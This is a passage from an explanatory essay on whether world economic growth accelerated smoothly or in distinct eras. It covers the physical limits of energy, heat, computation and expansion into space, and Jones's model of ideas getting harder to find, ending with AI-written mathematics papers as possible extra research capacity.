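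Roodman replied that Garfinkel had put too much weight on whether b is 1. Any value above 0 eventually sends the curve to infinity, and the top of Garfinkel's range is close to Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Roodman also objected that saying a curve "fits" means little without specifying how the errors should behave, because any curve fits if the errors can be anything. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms but still doubted the long acceleration, mainly because he thought the data were too poor to show it.

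The data are very poor. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours the continuous view, agreed that a modest error in the population estimate for the year 1 could change the overall pattern of growth.

Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before 1700 can depend on the estimate for the year 1. Suppose there were 5 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in the year 1 and 600 million in 1700. Population then tripled in the last 1,700 years. At the same rate, it would have grown about 640-fold in the 10,000 years before that, but it grew only 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. If there were instead 300 million people in the year 1, population only doubled by 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 59-fold over the earlier period, almost the same as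 the actual 60-fold, so the acceleration disappears. In the database of population history that Roodman used to weight his data, the uncertainty for the year 1 is 75% in either direction.

Income figures are no better. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that in DeLong's data, growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy. But DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, so his figures for growth and output aren't independent of each other. Roodman used a different method, but his figures show income per head falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose.

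Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains to estimate a region's population over time. The studies show bursts of growth at different times in different places and link them to the start of intensive farming. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance that this evidence was useless for the question. Christiano trusted it even less, because a change in how people live can also change the remains they leave.

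Because the data are so weak, much depends on which account seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it is simpler, and because growth sped up fairly steadily after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern, especially since potatoes and maize from the Americas raised populations elsewhere at that time. He also gives weight to how much industrial economies differ from earlier ones, with their fossil fuels, organised research and modern finance.

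Christiano had a good reply, which was that if many separate things drive growth and each changes at its own time, the total will rise smoothly. A long list of differences is evidence of a sudden break only if something made them arise together. Garfinkel offered an example of such a cause from the economic historian Robert Allen, in which growing trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. This explanation is plausible, but economic historians have proposed several others and don't all agree.

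Both sides may be partly right. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population grew almost exponentially until about 3000 BC. Growth then accelerated slowly until about 1700, when it switched to a much steeper curve. The slow curve would have reached infinity in 3130 and the steep one in 2030. On these figures, growth accelerated during the farming era and also changed abruptly at its end. Yakovenko's ancient figures have the same weaknesses as other ancient estimates, so the switch around 1700 is much better supported than the earlier acceleration.

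### The break around 1960

In Kremer's account, better technology leads to more people, but that stopped being true for the world as a whole in the 1960s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

The economist Oded Galor argues that parents had fewer children and invested more in each because advancing technology made education more valuable. Whatever the cause, people had become richer without having more children, so extra output mostly raised income per head. Earlier, new ideas had raised output, higher output had supported a larger population, and more people had produced more ideas. That loop broke when higher output stopped leading to more people.

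Economic growth slowed as well. By Maddison's estimates, world output grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by 3.2% a year over the next thirty years. Growth continued partly because poorer countries were catching up and partly because societies can produce more ideas without a larger population, by educating people better and employing more of them in research. These factors have not been enough to make growth accelerate.

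Steady growth is hard to explain. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman shows that if output feeds back into every input, including technology, a model economy tends to explode or shrink and almost never settles into steady growth. Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. So he can't rule out that these two centuries of steady growth are a pause in a longer acceleration.

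Growth might also be slowing. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages across countries and periods. If so, its percentage growth rate is slowly falling. Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2022), found that the distant past looks like a series of straight lines, each with a different yearly gain. These would be separate eras of another kind, with percentage growth slowing within each one.

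Yakovenko expected population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then decline. This already looks wrong, since the world has about 8.3 billion people and is adding close to 70 million a year. Even so, the population growth rate has been falling for more than half a century, and some economists think a shrinking population could eventually halt progress. AI systems that do research could instead restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers, because economies could then turn output directly into more researchers.

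Leonid Grinin and Andrey Korotayev, two Russian scholars of long-run social change, combine the past acceleration and a future slowdown in one model. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Worldwide Long-Term Technology Growth* (2020), written with Anton Grinin, they divide history since 40,000 BC into four systems of production: foraging, farming and crafts, industry, and a science-based system that began in the 1950s. They split each system into several phases and measure the speed of technological progress by how quickly one phase follows another.

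The dates fit a hyperbola very closely, and the curve reaches infinity early in this century. Since infinitely fast progress is impossible, the researchers expect technology to leave the curve. They forecast another burst of innovation from about the 2030s, after which progress would stop accelerating and begin to slow around the early 22nd century.

The close fit is weak evidence, because the authors chose the phases and their dates. People know more about recent history and tend to divide it more finely, which makes almost any list of turning points look like an acceleration. In 1947, François Meyer found an accelerating pattern with just four dates, from 4500 BC to AD 1750. The forecast of a slowdown depends on the authors' ideas about what the present technological revolution will do and when it will end, and doesn't follow from the hyperbola.

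### The next era and the last one

If Hanson is right about growth modes, another era is quite likely, but it would be strangely short. World product doubled eight or nine times in each completed mode. At one doubling every 2.3 weeks, a mode with that many doublings would last four or five months. If growth then sped up by the same factor again, the economy would double every few hours in the following mode. Roodman points out that such a sequence also leads to a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

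Hanson's modes are closer to a hyperbola than they first appear. The growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming, after output had grown almost 500-fold. It rose about 140-fold with industry, after output had grown about 200-fold. So over the long run the growth rate rose almost in proportion to the size of the economy, much as von Foerster and Kremer thought, but in steps. Whether growth is smooth or stepped matters a lot for when the next acceleration comes and how much warning people get, but less for whether one comes at all.

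A growth mode also differs from a homogeneous era, because living conditions may change completely while growth stays steady. A mode that began and ended within a year would not be a precedent for a long, stable final era.

On the continuous view, growth has never come in separate eras, so there is no next era to predict. Growth keeps accelerating until something stops it. The slowdown since the 1960s is the best evidence that something has already stopped it, though Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still describes the older record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

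If Garfinkel is right, history is a weaker guide to the future than either Hanson or Kremer suggests, and the Industrial Revolution might not be followed by another jump in growth. But he doesn't think another acceleration is improbable. Growth has already jumped twice, and he thinks that record alone would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Roodman takes seriously the possibility that there will be no more jumps.

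A few writers treat the present era as the last. The slowdown Grinin and Korotayev describe could lead to a plateau, although a slowdown alone doesn't show whether technology would stop at its maximum or below it. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, expects growth to end within 400 years, probably in collapse. He dates the start of this final phase to about 1700 by treating yearly figures for world output as independent draws from a probability distribution, even though each year's output depends heavily on the year before. The date is reasonable, but the method gives little reason to think that no other era will follow.

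Hanson also expects a last era, though for a different reason. He thinks a much faster growth mode would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. The world economy would need 1,000 years to double 43 times at 3% growth a year, but less than two years if it doubled every 2.3 weeks.

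## Physical limits to growth

Hanson claims that growth will reach fundamental limits even without a new, faster growth mode, because growth of just a few percent a year leads to impossible quantities within a few thousand years. If he is right, his argument supports the plateau view's premise that technology, or what people can make with it, has a ceiling.

### Counting atoms

In *Limits To Growth* (2009), Hanson considers a world of about ten billion people whose economy doubles every 15 years. In 10,000 years the economy would double 667 times, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. Its output would then equal that of 10²¹⁰ people at today's living standard.

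Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms and holds most of the mass within a million light years, so nobody could reach much more matter in 10,000 years. Each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people, one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times as well, or some combination of the two.

The exact growth rate hardly matters. At 3% a year, which is closer to recent growth, the economy would grow by a factor of 10¹²⁸ in 10,000 years, and each atom would still have to support 10⁶⁸ people. An economy that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰ in a million years.

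Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the same argument with 2% growth. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculated that 8,200 years of growth at that rate would multiply the economy by 3 × 10⁷⁰, which is several economies the size of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. His estimate of the number of atoms is high because it treats all of the galaxy's mass as hydrogen, although most of that mass is probably dark matter.

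Karnofsky concludes that the present is a very unusual time. If there is room for only about 82 more centuries of growth at today's rate, ours will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever. He expects that growth will fade, that a catastrophe will end it, or that it will speed up until it reaches the limits. Growth could continue for at most about 250 years if the economy doubled every year, and for at most 20 if it doubled every month. These limits therefore allow an intelligence explosion only if it is short.

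### Energy and heat

The physicist Thomas Murphy (2022) applied similar reasoning to energy in *Limits to economic growth*. He assumed that energy use, now about 18 terawatts, grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, roughly the pace of the past hundred years. At that rate, in just over 400 years people would use as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth provides, and in about 1,300 years they would use as much as the Sun's entire output. After another 1,100 years they would need the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy, long before anyone could have reached most of them.

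Nuclear fusion or some unknown source of energy would not help much on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter. In balance,

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = σT⁴

per square metre, where T is the temperature at which Earth radiates and σ is a physical constant. Absorbed sunlight averages about 240 watts per square metre. Waste heat is only about 0.03 watts now, but four centuries of tenfold growth would raise it to about 300. After adding a rough allowance for greenhouse gases, Murphy found that the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years.

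Growth in energy use has already been slowing, and he thinks it will stop well before waste heat becomes a serious problem. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* also argues that heat alone limits the size of Earth's economy, even without carbon emissions. Moving industry into space would avoid the heat limit, but not the limit set by the Sun's output.

### Computing

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated how much computing the laws of physics allow a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The less energy a physical system has, the longer it must take to move from one state to a clearly different one. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc²),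 the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory could hold about 10³¹ bits.

Nobody is likely to build this machine. It would contain a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd thought that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus might perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

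Lloyd compared these limits with Moore's law, which in its broad form holds that computing power doubles about every two years. He calculated that if the law continued to hold, computers would go from the 10¹⁰ operations a second of a laptop in 2000 to the ultimate limit in about 250 years. They would reach the ordinary-matter limit in about 200 years, only a few decades sooner, even though it is tens of billions of times lower.

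People can always build more computers, so a limit per kilogram doesn't limit the total. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman looked for a total limit that would apply to any civilisation. They started from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which will eventually carry distant matter out of reach for good. They imagined machines spreading at nearly the speed of light, turning matter into radiation and beaming it home. Even these machines would collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

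An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Processing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing the available energy by this amount gives at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the entire future. For comparison, Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe has performed about 10¹²⁰ operations so far.

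Since 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, computing that started with a single bit and doubled every 18 months would reach the limit in about 600 years. Krauss and Starkman therefore concluded that Moore's law can't last longer than that for any civilisation. Our own is already partway through that period, and Magnus Vinding reports in *The future of growth* (2017) that Krauss later put the maximum for us at less than 400 years.

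Lloyd notes that computers can in principle avoid the energy cost per bit by using only reversible operations, which lose no information. But the available energy still limits their speed. Applying Lloyd's formula to the energy that Krauss and Starkman thought a civilisation could collect gives a maximum of about 2 × 10¹⁰¹ operations a second, so processing speed would have to stop doubling before it exceeded that.

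### Why expansion into space is too slow

A growing civilisation could settle new star systems, but no faster than light can travel. Suppose it spreads in every direction at the speed of light, c, through space with an average density of matter ρ. After t years, the matter within reach is

M = (4/3)πρc³t³

The volume of a sphere expanding at a constant speed grows with the cube of time. Its percentage growth rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since the expansion began, so the rate keeps falling. The volume grows by 2% a year after 150 years, by 0.3% after 1,000 and by 0.03% after 10,000. Each doubling takes about 26% longer than the one before.

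A civilization that spreads through space at a constant speed occupies a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, and exponential growth always overtakes cubic growth. Between year 10,000 and year 20,000 of its spread, the sphere becomes eight times as large, while an economy growing at 2% a year becomes 10⁸⁶ times as large. The annual supply of resources that people can use only once, such as fuel, grows only with the square of time, because it comes from the surface of the sphere. If cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, even cubic growth eventually stops.

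*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) makes the extremely generous assumptions that the entire mass of the galaxy is turned into people, that production starts immediately, and that each person produces 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year for 100,000 years. Even this would be a return of only 0.3% a year on the value of what humanity could invest today. Growth of 2% a year over the same period would make the economy 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size.

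### The argument step by step

The general argument goes like this:

1. Everything people value depends on matter and energy within their reach.
2. Nothing travels faster than light, so the matter and energy within reach grow at most with the cube of time.
3. A given amount of matter and energy can provide only so much value.
4. Anything that grows at a constant percentage rate eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the cube of time.
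5. So the economy's average growth rate must fall towards zero.

The comparison between exponential and cubic growth is just mathematics, and the light-speed limit is very well supported. It's also hard to deny that value depends on physical things, since the people who value anything are physical. The weakest step is the claim that a given amount of matter can provide only a limited amount of value.

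That claim requires only that value per atom have some maximum, which can be enormous. Value doesn't have to be proportional to matter. The table shows the highest possible average growth rate for economies of different final sizes.

| Final size of the economy | Over 10,000 years | Over 100,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷⁰ times today's | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 10²⁰⁰ times today's | 4.7% | 0.46% | 0.046% |
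| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times today's | 26% | 2.3% | 0.23% |

Steady growth would eventually end even if estimates of the physical limits were wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude, though such an error could move the end by tens of thousands of years.

### Whether value can outgrow matter

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's atom counting. "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote on Econlib (2009). If people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he saw no reason why growth couldn't continue forever in simulations, where everyone could rule their own utopia.

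Economic value has grown faster than physical inputs. Murphy puts growth in world output at about 3% a year and growth in energy use at 2%, so the energy needed per dollar falls by 1% a year. Some of that fall comes from greater efficiency, which also has limits. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within about a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. The rest would have to come from a shift towards activities that use few resources, such as counselling or trading art.

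Murphy argues that non-physical activities can't keep the economy growing for long. Suppose physical production stops growing when it makes up half the economy, and total output still grows tenfold each century. Physical goods would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would be almost free, even though everyone needs them and the supply is limited. Murphy finds this absurd, so he thinks the physical share must stop falling and total growth must stop with it.

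The last step doesn't follow. Suppose people always spend 5% of their income on energy. As they get richer, the price of energy can rise along with their incomes, so that 5% buys the same amount of energy as before while the rest buys more of everything else. A minimum share of spending on energy limits how cheap energy can get, but not how much value people can get from it.

Replying to Caplan, Hanson agreed that virtual reality would be appealing, but doubted that creatures like us could enjoy anything 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as a subsistence life. He imagined someone living at subsistence who must choose between a guaranteed rise to today's average living standard, 20 times higher, and a gamble. In the gamble, they roll 69 ten-sided dice and get a living standard 10¹⁴⁰ times higher only if every die comes up 1.

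If wellbeing rises with the square root of income, this person should take the gamble. The certain offer is worth √20, or about 4.5. The gamble is worth about 11, because √10¹⁴⁰ is 10⁷⁰ and the chance of winning is 10⁻⁶⁹. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough to justify such a bet.

But this result depends heavily on the square root. Economists often assume instead that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. The person would then want almost a 1% chance of winning before giving up the certain offer, because the enormous living standard would be only about 100 times as big an improvement on subsistence as today's average. So the dice show how strange such an income would be under one common assumption about risk, but not that it is impossible.

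In his second Econlib post, Caplan then imagined a universe with one inhabitant and a very good virtual reality machine, where this person is a god whose every thought comes true. He asked why we shouldn't call this person's living standard infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether the person would accept half his income for most of his life in exchange for an arbitrarily short time as a god. If he wouldn't, then being a god isn't infinitely valuable to him. This is a good answer to the claim about infinity and doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, but it doesn't rule out very large finite values.

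In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021), Karnofsky tried to estimate how large an economy could become. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, then imagined one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a full year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach this total value in about 9,000 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each person's year to be worth some 20 billion times more.

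He allows that this is possible in theory. But he thinks people who understood value well enough to create it on that scale would quickly arrange matter in the best way and approach the limit, rather than improve by 2% a year for thousands of years.

Another defence of endless growth is that people can combine ideas like ingredients, so they will never run out of combinations to try. Naudé (2023), in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, quotes the economist Paul Romer's calculation of how many recipes people can make from 100 ingredients. Choosing four in order gives 94 million possibilities, and choosing ten gives more than the number of seconds since the big bang.

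Hanson accepts that the supply of possible designs is effectively endless. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he argues that useful improvements will still become astronomically rare. That seems plausible for engines and lamps, which have known physical limits. It is harder to judge for art and entertainment, where Hanson relies on a view about what creatures like us can enjoy.

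Physics alone gives a much looser limit. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the space humanity could reach in 100,000 years could store 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write down a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits. An economy growing at 2% a year would take about 10¹³⁵ years to reach a number that long. They conclude that value is finite, though they don't think it consists of storing large numbers. But the limits that would be reached within 10,000 years depend on both the number of atoms and a judgement about how much value people could get from each one.

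### Incomplete physics and failed forecasts

Our understanding of physics might be wrong in ways that change these limits. Vinding thinks it's unlikely that people could someday travel faster than light, draw energy from an unknown source or reach other universes, but he can't rule out any of these. He also points out that the limits might be tighter than we think. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, for example, argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer by a factor of about a thousand if it runs many operations in parallel, and about a billion if it runs them one after another.

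New physics would have to remove the limits for exponential growth to continue indefinitely, because raising them would only delay its end. If a discovery made ten billion times more resources available, resource use growing at 2% a year would exhaust them in less than 1,200 years. If cosmic expansion stopped accelerating, Krauss and Starkman's total would no longer apply, but the speed of light would still prevent the volume a civilization occupies from growing faster than the cube of time.

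People have wrongly predicted limits to growth before. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill all expected growth to be temporary. According to Murphy, they treated land as the ultimate resource and didn't foresee what fossil fuels would make possible.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, modelled population, food, industry, resources and pollution. Most of its scenarios ended in collapse before 2100, often around the middle of this century. Economists strongly criticised it, and many people now regard it as refuted. Murphy replies that the report explored possible patterns rather than making explicit predictions, and that it is too early to reject them. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the scenarios are accurate.

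Vinding thinks the physical limits are different because they rely on well-tested laws, while the earlier forecasts relied on doubtful assumptions about food and natural resources. This is mostly right, because although people escaped the limits of land by burning coal, every source of energy produces heat and no known technology moves matter faster than light. The failed forecasts are a better reason to doubt Hanson's and Karnofsky's judgements about the most value an atom could support than to doubt the physical limits, since earlier writers also underestimated what people could do with the resources they had.

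### How soon, and at what level

The calculations give the latest dates by which growth must slow, under generous assumptions. They don't predict when it will slow. Growth could end this century for reasons unrelated to the number of atoms in the galaxy, such as war, falling population or a lack of new ideas.

Physical limits also don't imply that growth will end near today's level. The Sun's power output is about 20 trillion times what people now use, and today's computers are far below Lloyd's limits. In the debate *Two Murphys, Part 2* (2026), the moderator describes Murphy as inferring that planetary limits won't allow modernity to continue. That claim is much stronger than his energy calculation supports, and it depends on evidence about ecological damage and scarce materials. Vinding's suggestion that the fastest growth may already be behind us depends on recent economic data rather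 than on physics.

Growth can continue even when the growth rate is close to zero. A civilisation spreading at the speed of light would add more matter each year than the year before for as long as cubic growth lasted, even as its percentage growth rate fell. Knowledge could keep growing too. Murphy expects innovation and improvements in quality to continue after economic growth ends. If a civilisation made one important discovery every year, the growth rate of its knowledge would approach zero, but it would keep learning at least until it ran out of room to store what it knew.

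Income per head might not keep rising. Hanson concludes that within a million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which population could grow. If people then had as many children as they could support, incomes would fall towards subsistence, as they did in the farming era.

The strongest form of the open-ended view, that growth has no ceiling, conflicts with known physics unless value per atom can increase without limit. The weaker form, that the ceiling is too far away to matter for planning, is reasonable if growth stays at 2% a year, since the limits could be thousands of years away. It is much less reasonable if AI makes the economy double every month, because Karnofsky's limit would then be at most 20 years away.

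## Levelling off below the physical limits

The limits set by physics are so distant that technological progress could stop long before reaching them. New ideas might become harder to find while fewer people look for them. Economists have studied this possibility closely because most of them think new ideas are the main source of rising incomes.

### An equation for new ideas

The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, treats research as a kind of production, in which researchers use existing knowledge to make new ideas. One way to write his equation is

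dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive researchers are.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If λ is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

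Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, g:

g = δL^λ / A^β

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. Each time technology doubles, A^β rises eightfold, so it takes eight times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate.

If the number of researchers is fixed, the equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 − β. Growth is exponential if β is 0 and hyperbolic if β is negative. If β is positive, the growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. With β = 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, the level of technology would take 233 years to double and another 1,867 years to double again.

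Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers. The growth rate g stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. When the number of researchers grows at rate n, L^λ grows at rate λn, while A^β grows at rate βg. Setting these equal gives

g = λn/β

Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers.

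### When the number of researchers shrinks

Women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and the world's population may eventually decline. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones works out what would happen to technology if it did. He assumes that research shrinks along with the population, so L = L₀e^(−ηt), where L₀ is the number of researchers at the start and η is the rate of decline. Putting this into the equation and collecting the A terms on one side gives

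A^(β−1) dA = δL₀^λ e^(−ληt) dt

Integrating both sides, and writing A₀ and g₀ for the level and growth rate of technology at the start, gives

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg₀/λη)(1 − e^(−ληt))

As time passes, e^(−ληt) shrinks towards zero, so technology approaches a ceiling:

A/A₀ = (1 + βg₀/λη)^(1/β)

For example, let λ = 1 and β = 3, with ideas growing by 1% a year at first and the number of researchers falling by 1% a year. The ceiling is then 4^(1/3), or about 1.59. Technology never gets more than 59% above its starting level, and it is halfway there after about 49 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years for the halfway point, but those figures match a decline of 0.5% a year.)

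The ceiling exists because total future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all future researchers together will do only as much research as today's researchers could do in 100 years.

The table shows how far technology could rise, as a multiple of its starting level, for different values of β and rates of decline. In every case, λ is 1 and technology initially grows by 1% a year.

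| β | Researchers fall 1% a year | 0.5% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 243 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

A slow decline allows enormous progress if ideas are not getting much harder to find. But if β is 3, the ceiling is low even when the decline is very slow.

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. It is a plateau below the technological maximum, but it is unlikely to be a stable last era, because the population keeps shrinking. If the population fell by 1% a year, today's 8.3 billion people would become fewer than 10 million in about 670 years, and at some point there would be too few people to keep advanced industry running. Jones assumes that people never lose knowledge. If they lost it at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall. This may have happened in Tasmania, where technology declined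 over thousands of years of isolation.

In the model, parents don't consider that their children might have ideas that benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this, but Jones finds that if it waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge and so few people that an extra person adds almost nothing to growth, so there is no longer a reason to encourage more births than parents would choose. This result depends on judging policies by the welfare of a family and its descendants, which is one of several standards economists use.

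Jones doesn't present this as a forecast. The decline would have to continue for centuries, and groups that have many children would make up a growing share of the population in the meantime. But the model shows how technology could level off far below the physical limits without a catastrophe or anyone choosing to stop.

### How fast ideas are getting harder to find

The size of β is an empirical question. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth rates with research effort in several industries and in the United States economy as a whole. In every case, research effort was rising and growth per researcher was falling.

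Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density had risen about three-million-fold over that period, so with λ = 1, β is ln 18 / ln 3,000,000, or about 0.2. This is quite low, and means that each doubling made the next one only about 15% harder.

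For the economy as a whole, β is about 3. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes the researchers' estimate that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. A population of constant size couldn't sustain this for long. If half a percent of its people were researchers at the start, everyone would have to be a researcher after about a century.

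These estimates depend on how accurately research is measured. Jones suspects that official figures leave out a lot of it, such as the work of starting a new company. If a larger share of research was informal in the past, effort has grown less than it seems and β is lower than 3. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for β to be zero, since research effort has increased many times over while growth has been flat or falling.

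Jones also estimates where growth came from. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and he divides this roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it can't last |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| More education | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
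| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 | Waste can't fall below zero |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It lasts only while the population grows |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |

The third row mostly reflects less discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones admits that the figure is little more than a guess. The split between research and population is also partly an assumption. But the general pattern is convincing. More than 80% of the growth came from changes that can happen only once, and one of them, the rise in schooling, may be nearly over. Americans' average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and the numbers finishing high school and college have levelled off since the 1990s.

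If population growth were the only source left, income per person would grow by about 0.3% a year and take over 200 years to double. Growth could fall to its long-run rate quite fast. Suppose technology is growing by 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%. With β = 3, growth would slow to 1.5% in 14 years, but with the value of β for chips, that would take about 200 years.

Charles Kenny's *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (2023) adds that researchers are getting older, need longer to learn existing knowledge, and have to work in larger teams. People have also become less willing to take risks, and they increasingly want better services, such as care and teaching, where productivity is hard to raise. Kenny concludes that technology is near the top of an S-curve, although he expects progress to continue slowly as long as there are people.

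Kenny's reasons for expecting a slowdown are good, but how far along the S-curve technology is now is much less certain. S-curve forecasts tend to put the slowdown close to the date of the forecast, and he acknowledges that his measures, which include patent counts, miss many of the ways technology improves people's lives.

### Whether growth has already peaked

Magnus Vinding thinks the fastest growth in history may already be over. In *The future of growth*, he notes that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and has since doubled three times, yet it now grows by only about 3%. Earlier in history, he argues, three doublings were enough to produce faster growth. He calls the chance that growth has peaked only "non-trivial", and allows that a new and much faster growth mode could still arrive.

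The slowdown is real, but the comparison with earlier history is weaker than it looks. If Hanson is right, the growth rate stayed roughly constant through seven or eight doublings of the farming economy, so three doublings without an acceleration would not be unusual. A fall of almost half in the growth rate would still be odd. Slower population growth explains around 40% of that fall, which supports Jones's account more than the idea that technology itself is nearing its limits.

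Other evidence comes from computing. Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers grew exponentially from the early 1990s until about 2010 to 2013 and then slowed. By the time he wrote, all 500 together were slower than the single fastest machine would have been if the old trend had continued. He thinks this matters for AI too, because better software has mostly depended on better hardware. He also wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped growing after 2018, but the largest runs have since grown far beyond that level.

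Vinding also cites economists' long-range projections, most of which show growth continuing to decline. These projections are a reason to doubt a growth explosion, but they rely heavily on recent trends, so they would be slow to reflect a change in who does the research, such as AI systems taking over from people.

### More researchers, human or artificial

Jason Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but denies that this leads to stagnation. This has been happening since the Stone Age, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and it alone would have slowed growth throughout history. Growth sped up instead because more people were looking for ideas, with more education and better tools.

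He also rejects the economist Robert Gordon's argument that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 could happen only once. He argues that this is true of every invention, and that when one field runs out of easy discoveries, people open another, as they did with computing and later with mRNA vaccines.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers stagnation from β alone. But new fields don't remove the problem, because the economy-wide estimate of β already covers decades when computing was a new field. Crawford agrees that in Jones's model a constant population would mean a "gentle plateau", with growth fading towards zero.

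People could delay this by training more researchers, especially in India and China. Jones calls this "finding new Einsteins" and includes women whom discrimination has kept out of research. But with λ = 1 and β = 3, having ten times as many researchers would eventually make technology only about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2). Better tools for researchers also help, but Crawford notes that they have long been improving and already contribute to the growth we see.

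AI could change this by doing the research itself. Both Crawford and Jones suggest this as a way out, and there is now evidence from mathematics that it is possible. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by one of its unreleased models, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The company withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

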